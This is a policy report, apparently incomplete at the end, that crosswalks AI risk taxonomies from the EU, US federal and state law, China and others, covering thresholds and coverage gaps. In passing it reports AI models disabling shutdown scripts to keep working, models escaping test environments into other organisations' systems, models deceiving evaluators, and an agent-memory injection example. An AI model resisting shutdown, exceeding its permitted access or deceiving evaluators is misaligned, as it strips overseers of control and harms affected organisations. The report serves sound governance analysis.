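# Comparing national AI risk taxonomies: which catastrophic risks they cover unevenly or miss

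## What does it mean to crosswalk AI risk lists, and what counts as a gap?

A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of harm, or sources of harm, that a document attributes to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have written many. The European Union has one in its AI Act and another in the accompanying code of practice. The main US federal list is in the generative-AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency that writes technical standards. Its list has twelve entries, from weapons information to intellectual property. Some US states have also written severe AI risks into law. China's current list is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes the country's AI security standards. Britain,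 Singapore, South Korea and Japan have lists as well.

In this report, a crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one taxonomy to those of another and marks the entries that have no match. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, a NIST guide to comparing security and privacy documents, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) observe that people use "crosswalk" and "mapping" widely but define them inconsistently. They use "crosswalk" for a mapping that records only that two items are related, not how. That is too little information for comparing severe risks, so the method below borrows from the guide's more detailed kinds of mapping.

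A crosswalk can show a developer which risks on another list are missing from its own. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's plan for managing its most capable models, covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds four risks in the EU's code of practice, and one of them, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart among Meta's three. Crosswalks also help regulators, who, according to Scarfone and colleagues, need to know how far meeting one standard helps an organisation meet a second, and which parts of the second it does not cover.

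Treaty negotiators have a more basic need to understand what each side means by its terms. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue between US and Chinese experts on AI and national security. According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other, so each team wrote its own glossary. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). China Daily quotes Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, on the purpose: "It's about understanding why we define things differently." Governments may soon need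 such glossaries themselves, because the two heads of state agreed in May 2026 to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk here means a risk of mass casualties, of damage of around a billion dollars or more, or of lasting loss of human control. Other writers use much higher thresholds. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the US experts require permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's population (nearly 70 million people in the United States), or for half of its infrastructure or livable environment to become unusable. Chin's example is several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order. An attack that killed 100,000 people would fall short of both thresholds on deaths alone, so they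 are poorly suited to comparing laws. Where a law sets its own threshold, the comparison includes it.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. Uplift is the added ability an AI system gives someone to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. Measured uplift depends a good deal on the baseline. The studies of biological threats that NIST drew on in 2024 compared language models with ordinary search engines.

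Autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue a task over many steps without human direction. Self-replication is its ability to make and run copies of itself without human help. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Autonomy does not imply loss of control, since a system can work alone for a week and still stop when told to.

Even the two glossary teams define loss of control differently. Brookings defines it as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military-law scholar Li Qiang finds no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposes a two-part one. The first part, that humans cannot oversee the system or intervene, is close to the Brookings wording. The second covers any system that fails to operate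 according to the objectives humans intended. Read literally, that would include a navigation app that sends a driver to the wrong town.

### Why entries seldom match one to one

Suppose a criminal uses a language model to shut down a power grid. This event falls under failure of essential services in a list sorted by harm, misuse in one sorted by cause, cyber offence in one sorted by capability, and energy in one sorted by sector. In a list sorted by properties of the system, it might fall under weak safeguards. All five lists cover the event, but under categories that mean different things.

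Real lists mix these principles. NIST labels each of its twelve risks by its outcome, its object or its source, so "Environmental Impacts" (an outcome) appears beside "Value Chain and Component Integration" (a source). NIST also suggests regrouping the risks into technical faults, misuse by humans and effects on society, which puts data privacy in all three groups. TC260 sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology, in its use, or in its wider effects on society. Chin describes catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the model causes it by succeeding or failing at something, and whether a human or an AI acts.

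An entry in one list often matches several in another. Brookings has a single definition of loss of control. TC260's 2026 framework lists models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions among the faults of the technology, and AI escaping human control among the effects on society. A reader who stopped at the first match would miss the other.

### The method

Scarfone and colleagues designed their approach for cybersecurity and privacy, but they expect it to work for other kinds of information. It has six steps when adapted to AI risks.

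1. Choose the documents, and work from the texts themselves. Summaries can differ on simple facts: Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts three classes of risk in TC260's first framework, of 2024, while SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and Chin count two.
2. Break each document into entries. The level of detail is a choice. Scarfone and colleagues imagine a document with 10 broad concepts, 100 middling ones and 1,000 narrow ones, and warn that mapping all 1,000 may take more time than is practical and give readers detail they do not want.
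3. Fix a reference list of risks. Comparing eight jurisdictions with each other takes 28 separate comparisons, against eight if each meets the same reference list.
4. Match each entry to the reference list by meaning, and write down the reason for the match.
5. Grade how strongly each jurisdiction covers each risk.
6. Record the scope (which systems, which actors, which stage of development) and any threshold of severity.

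Matching entries takes most of the judgement in a crosswalk. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish three grounds for a match: similar wording, similar meaning, and similar results when someone follows the text. On any of these grounds, two entries can be equal, overlap or be unrelated, or one can contain the other. The relationship can depend on which ground is used. For example, two NIST frameworks contain nearly identical sentences about managing identities, but one says "users" and the other "individuals". The sentences only overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. China's weapons entry is a case of overlap in meaning, because TC260 adds missiles to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and leaves out radiological ones.

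Two careful people can still disagree about a match. Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a sample and having other experts review it, to limit the effect of one person's bias. They also suggest checking pairs in the reverse direction, which sometimes reveals relationships the first pass missed.

The coverage scale has four grades. A risk is absent if a jurisdiction's documents do not mention it, named if they only mention it, guided if they set out recommended practice, and binding if they impose an enforceable legal duty. If a jurisdiction's documents differ in how they cover a risk, the highest grade applies.

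### Four kinds of gap

The most obvious gap is a missing entry, where the list does not mention the risk. For example, a ministry's list might cover fraud, bias and privacy but not engineered pathogens.

An entry is uneven when two lists name the same risk but define it differently or set different thresholds for it, which is visible only when the lists are compared. For example, one country might count a cyberattack as severe once it has killed 50 people, while its neighbour might count any break-in to a government network as severe. Both lists would include "cyberattack", but a company might have to report an incident in one country and not in the other.

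An entry without duty is a listed risk that nobody is obliged to act on. For example, an agency might publish a careful guide to testing whether models can copy themselves to outside servers, but if no law requires developers to run the test, they can ignore it.

A scope gap occurs when rules cover a risk but not the system, actor or stage of development that poses it. For example, a law might require companies to test models for weapons risks before selling them. That requirement would not apply to a company's strongest model if only its own engineers used it.

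The grades show only some kinds of gap. "Absent" marks a missing entry, and "named" or "guided" marks an entry without duty. A risk graded "binding" can still have an uneven entry or a scope gap, so the method records scope and threshold separately. One risk can also have several gaps.

A gap in this sense is an entry missing from a list, and the omission may be deliberate. In 2024 NIST listed only risks that already had empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The evidence has since changed, and in September 2026 TC260 cited industry reports of models that, when a user told them to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. A risk that NIST had reason to omit in 2024 still counts as a gap if the list omits it today.

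### Two worked matches

NIST's entry for "confabulation" and the entry for output "hallucination" in TC260's 2026 framework have different names but nearly the same meaning. NIST describes false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. TC260 describes output that does not fit reality, is pure invention, or departs from the context the model was given. NIST also includes outputs that stray from the prompt or contradict earlier statements, which covers TC260's point about context. Both bodies attribute the problem to the statistical way models work. NIST gives "hallucination" as the colloquial name and notes that some commenters object to it because it attributes human characteristics to a machine.

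The two entries differ in scope. NIST's entry covers only generative AI, and its example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. TC260 raises hallucination again under robots and other machines that act in the physical world, where a bad decision can injure someone. The crosswalk can record the two entries as equal in meaning and note the wider Chinese scope.

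"Loss of control" is the opposite case, one phrase with two meanings. It occurs in the English headings of two entries in TC260's 2025 framework, the edition before the current one. One heading is about loss of control over knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The other is about AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control; Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes its warning of AI "vying with humanity for control". The two scenarios have almost nothing in common:

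| | Weapons entry | Human-control entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What slips out of control | Knowledge of how to make weapons | The AI system |
| Who acts | Extremists or terrorists who use AI | The AI system |
| Does the AI do what its user asks? | Yes | No |
| Countermeasure | Keep sensitive data out of training | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" |

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) provides countermeasures that show weapons misuse and loss of control are separate risks. Filtering weapons data out of a model's training does not stop the model from copying itself, and a shutdown switch is little use against a terrorist who already has instructions for making a weapon.

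Translation explains only part of the confusion. The Chinese word *shikong* ("loss of control") is in the heading of the weapons entry, and TC260 uses the same word in its general principle of keeping AI under human control. The entry on AI escaping uses a different expression, closer to "breaking away from human control". Informed readers also conflate the two senses. Li Qiang lists the weapons entry under the definition of loss of control, and Jiang's article discusses it under the subheading "Preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer treat the two as separate risks, which is the better reading. A crosswalk that matched entries by wording would count an extra Chinese entry on runaway AI and might leave China's weapons row blank.

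### The reference list and the order of jurisdictions

The later tables use one reference list of severe risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, autonomy, self-replication, loss of control, automated AI research and internal use. Automated AI research means AI systems improving AI systems, up to repeated self-improvement. Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without release. A further group covers severe risks that researchers discuss but governments may have left out. Two of Chin's six catastrophic risks, gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk, are candidates for this group.

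This list mixes different kinds of category as much as the official lists do. Autonomy is a capability, loss of control is an outcome, and internal use is a stage in a model's life cycle. They have separate rows because a government can cover one and overlook another.

For every risk, the jurisdictions come in the same order: the EU, the US federal government, the US states, China, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. The order is not a ranking.

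## How do the EU and the United States sort AI risks, and whom do they bind?

The EU and two US states place legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The US federal government has written guidance and reached agreements with companies, but it cannot enforce them. These governments also classify risks by different criteria, such as how an AI system is used or how many people it kills.

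### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure, must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A third tier is subject only to transparency rules. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves most other systems, such as spam filters, unregulated. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

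Sorting by use works badly for language models because the same model can draft a letter, screen a job applicant or help plan an attack, so its tier would change with each user. Legislators therefore added a separate track for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. All providers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk" have further duties, which include nearly all of the Act's rules on catastrophic risk.

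The Code of Practice chapter reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale to the businesses and users that depend on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it covers harms well short of catastrophe.

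The Act sets a compute threshold for deciding which models are covered. Article 51, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). By this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, while one with 100 billion parameters and the same data would need about 0.9 × 10^25, just under it.

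Compute is only a proxy for systemic risk, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains in its account of the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* summary. It must then consider criteria including the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data.

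It is doubtful that 10^25 is still the right threshold. When the European Commission explained it in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a handful of companies were developing models above it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed as they wrote that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In their July 2025 statement, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or consider measures other than compute. If the threshold doesn't change, the same duties will apply to more and more models that are far behind the frontier.

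Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Code of Practice largely supplies the list of risks to assess, which the article omits.

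### Four fixed risks and an open search

The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only those with duties under Article 55, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm AKD. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

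Signatories identify risks in two ways. One uses a fixed list of four "specified systemic risks": CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory must treat all four as risks of its model and assess each one.

The other route is an open search that starts from five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to animal welfare. The provider then considers the nature of each candidate risk, including how fast it could strike and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers the possible sources, which may be the model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies or the setting in which people use it. Finally, it decides which candidates are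 systemic risks.

This second route leaves much to the provider, which can conclude that concentration of power is not a systemic risk but cannot do the same for cyber offence. Suppose a company's model can do the work of thousands of officials. The company has to list concentration of power as a candidate risk, and it may note that a small group could cause the harm and that the result would be hard to undo. But if it concludes that the risk is not systemic, it need do nothing more about it unless the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, objects.

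The Code also applies a stricter test to the fixed risks later in the process. For each, the signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. For a risk found in the open search, the signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In both cases, it may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The Code sets no common level for any tier, so two signatories could set different limits for the same weapons risk.

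The Code names 14 capabilities as possible sources of risk, including automating AI research and self-replication. It treats them as possible causes of the listed risks, chiefly loss of control, and does not require anyone to assess them as risks in their own right. They are easy to mistake for listed risks when building a crosswalk. A crosswalk can still match the Code's entries on automating AI research and self-replication to its own rows on those topics, provided it records their weaker status.

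The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many smaller firms. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers were not on the list.

It is debatable how to grade a risk that a voluntary code names but a binding law does not. "Binding" seems the better grade for the four specified risks. Article 55 obliges every covered provider to deal with systemic risks, whether or not it has signed the code, and a company that ignored one of the four would struggle to persuade the AI Office that it had complied. The case for "binding" is weaker for risks that appear only as examples in the open search, since a provider can lawfully decide that they do not apply to its model.

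### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that legislators rushed the law through to postpone the rules on high-risk systems before those rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amendments also ban two more practices from 2 December 2026, both involving AI systems that make sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images.

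The delay did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, according to the National Law Review. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, says the AI Office has had full powers of investigation and enforcement since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

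The EU's two tracks for severe risks take effect at different times. A company that sells a frontier language model already has enforceable duties on cyber offence. AI software for managing a power grid is on the high-risk list, but most of the seller's resulting duties do not start until December 2027.

### NIST: properties first, then twelve risks

The US Congress has passed no counterpart to the AI Act. The main federal documents come from NIST, which has no power to regulate AI companies. Its general AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI but does not list hazards. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

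NIST made this choice because it wrote the framework for any organisation in any sector, whatever it uses AI for. A hospital and a bank face different hazards, but both can ask whether a system is reliable and whether anyone can explain its output. The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

Properties are hard to map to hazards in a crosswalk because the two match poorly. "Secure and resilient" covers model theft and the corruption of training data, but it does not obviously cover a criminal using a secure model to write malware. A developer could judge that a system has all seven characteristics, and the system could still help someone build or use a weapon.

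NIST moved closer to a list of hazards in July 2024 with the framework's generative-AI volume, NIST AI 600-1. Its twelve risks are:

1. CBRN information or capabilities
2. Confabulation
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias or homogenization
7. Human-AI configuration (for example, people relying too much on a system)
8. Information integrity (including large-scale disinformation)
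9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration (for example, flaws inherited from someone else's data or software)

NIST lists the risks alphabetically, which is why weapons come first. For each risk, it suggests actions that an organisation can take, so "guided" is the natural grade. Some entries may not last, because the Trump administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

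States can give these documents legal weight that NIST cannot. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company accused of certain violations has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative-AI volume. Compliance is still voluntary, but a company that ignores the document cannot use this defence.

A third document, NIST AI 800-1, covers deliberate misuse of the most capable models and is the closest thing to federal guidance written specifically for severe risks. It describes how a developer should anticipate misuse, measure the risk before release and respond to incidents afterwards. It mostly does not cover loss of control. NIST published a second draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version since.

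### Voluntary testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the office within NIST that works on severe risks. The administration created it in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, focusing on areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

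The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a presidential order of 2 June, gave intelligence agencies the leading role in a new scheme for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading these provisions as a licensing requirement.

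The order's threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The framework that officials built from the order may be broader, but they have not published it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the government's briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The EU's systemic-risk duties, by contrast, apply to both open and closed models.

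Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported in July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that frontier developers now need the government's permission in practice. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly objects that the government can suspend a company's main product "under criteria the public has never seen".

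According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the June order does not invoke any statute that would allow a permit system, and courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one without such authority. Both accounts can be right, because the pressure on Anthropic came from export-control law, not the order.

On the coverage scale, federal coverage of cyber risk is "guided" at most, not "binding", and its threshold is unknown. The export controls had legal force, but they stopped two particular models and set no rules for other developers on which risks to assess or what level of risk was too high. Companies also cannot comply with a threshold they have not seen, and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders do not know. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress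 analysis, so the two critiques are not independent.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later government statements list under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

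- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the rest.

The accord sorts safeguards more than risks. It mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says companies should make sure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. That last item came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

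According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

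Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, so a company that misses the January deadline breaks no law. Meta signed the accord 14 months after it refused to sign the EU Code, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but are not among the accord's six signatories. A company's voluntary commitments can therefore cover different risks in the EU and the United States, even when it sells the same model in both places.

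### California and New York count casualties

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

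The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many incidents. If a model helped 1,000 fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but they would come from 1,000 incidents. Gradual damage, such as declining trust in elections, has no obvious place in the definition either. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such limit, so it could include both.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would trigger systemic-risk duties in the EU but fall outside the Californian law. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report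 critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each developer sets its own thresholds for how safe a model has to be. Signatories to the EU Code also set their own tiers. The penalties differ much more. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with €10 billion in annual turnover up to €300 million.

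New York's RAISE Act began with a different test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 referred to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. An accident with 70 victims would have counted in California but not in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendments introduced California's definition of catastrophic risk and its compute and revenue thresholds. Some differences remain, including New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

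Federal action has not displaced either law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state statute by order. The June 2026 order has no provision on state AI laws, and the accord creates no federal rules that could conflict with them. Congress could still override both states' laws. Even without an override, SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own incident reports.

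### The documents side by side

| Document | Date | Force | Addressee | Sorting principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, tiers for systems | 2024; most high-risk duties from December 2027 | Binding | Providers and users of AI systems | Use |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk track | 2024; enforceable since August 2026 | Binding; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission | Capability of the model |
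| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Four fixed risks, plus a search by type of harm |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Voluntary | Any organisation | Properties of trustworthy AI |
| NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024 | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Mixed; alphabetical |
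| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 | Draft of voluntary guidance | Developers of the most capable models | Deliberate misuse |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for companies | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Cyber capability; classified threshold |
| White House Accord | September 2026; minimum standards due January 2027 | Voluntary | Six companies | Layers of control |
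| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Binding; up to $1 million per violation | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Size of harm and kind of incident |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed December 2025; in force January 2027 | Binding; up to $3 million for repeat violations | Large developers, with California's thresholds | Size of harm and kind of incident |

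## How do China, Britain, Singapore, South Korea and Japan sort AI risks?

Of these five countries, only South Korea legally requires developers of the largest AI models to manage safety risks in general. China has binding rules on generative AI, but they mostly concern content, and its long list of severe risks is non-binding guidance. Britain, Singapore and Japan rely on government testing, voluntary frameworks and laws written for other purposes.

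### Three editions of China's framework

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. TC260's parent body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator for AI, data and online services. Geopolitechs argues that the yearly editions keep the CAC influential in AI policy.

Version 1.0 separated inherent risks, which came from the technology, from application risks, which came from its use. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, lists four domains of application risk in that edition: networks, the real world, cognition and ethics. TC260 put the possibility of AI escaping human control in the ethics domain, next to challenges to the traditional social order.

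Version 2.0 (2025) added a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society. SESEC's examples include job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. TC260 also reorganised its advice by stage of a system's life, having organised it by type of stakeholder in the 2024 edition.

Version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, keeps the three classes:

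- **Inherent risks** are flaws in models, algorithms, data, or the hardware and software they run on. Examples are poisoned training data and stolen model weights.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI carelessly, excessively or maliciously, or when a deployed system does damage.
- **Derivative risks** are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

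TC260's list of inherent risks includes a political one: "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. NIST's similar-looking value-chain entry concerns flawed components from other suppliers, so a crosswalk should record the two as overlapping at most.

The main additions in 2026 are separate headings for agents and embodied AI, both among the application risks. An agent is an AI system that can plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. TC260 sorts agent risks by the part of the agent that fails: its identity and permissions, planning, tool use, or memory. For example, an attacker could plant a false instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent might act on it weeks later.

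Embodied AI means robots, vehicles and other machines that AI controls. The risks TC260 lists for it are perception errors, physical accidents, harm from close contact with people, and failures that spread through a group of machines. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that these headings are new because agents' actions in cyberspace now have physical effects. Earlier digital technology mostly carried information from the real world into cyberspace.

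Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing agent risks, which at nine pages in the Chinese text is almost as long as the whole classification of risks. An earlier 90-page TC260 report on agent safety maps risks onto capabilities such as perception and planning, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The CAC and two economic ministries had also issued a policy document on agents in May 2026, according to Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

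The new headings make the framework more up to date but harder to match with other taxonomies, because "agents" is a type of system while the cybersecurity heading covers a type of harm. If an agent broke into a hospital's network to finish a task its user gave it, the event could belong under agent planning, under cyberattacks that AI starts on its own, or under unexpected model behaviour, which the framework classes as an inherent risk.

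The official English translation uses two different words for the same Chinese term. The heading for the third class of risk is "Secondary safety risks from AI", but the heading for the matching countermeasures refers to "derivative safety risks". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, also notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and blurs the distinction between frontier risk, public safety and the security of the regime.

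### How TC260 grades risks

Version 1.0 only mentioned grading AI systems. Since version 2.0, TC260 has graded risks by the scenario in which people use the system, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A chatbot that recommends films to a few thousand people would be low on all three factors, while an agent that schedules power stations for a whole province without anyone approving its steps would be high on all of them. Most systems fall between these, so the result depends on how a regulator weighs the factors. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wants the regulators of each sector to adapt it.

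This scheme is closer to the EU's tiers for AI systems than to its track for general-purpose models. The same model can be low risk in a film app and high risk in a control room. Training compute is not one of the three factors, so the scheme has no equivalent of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold or California's 10^26. It is also awkward to apply to an undeployed model, which has no scenario or scale of use.

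Formal standards may set more precise rules. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the committee's priorities for 2026 included risk grading and agent safety. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in May.

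The 2026 edition puts more weight on matching safeguards to the level of risk, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. In the report, an official researcher describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

### What Chinese developers have to do

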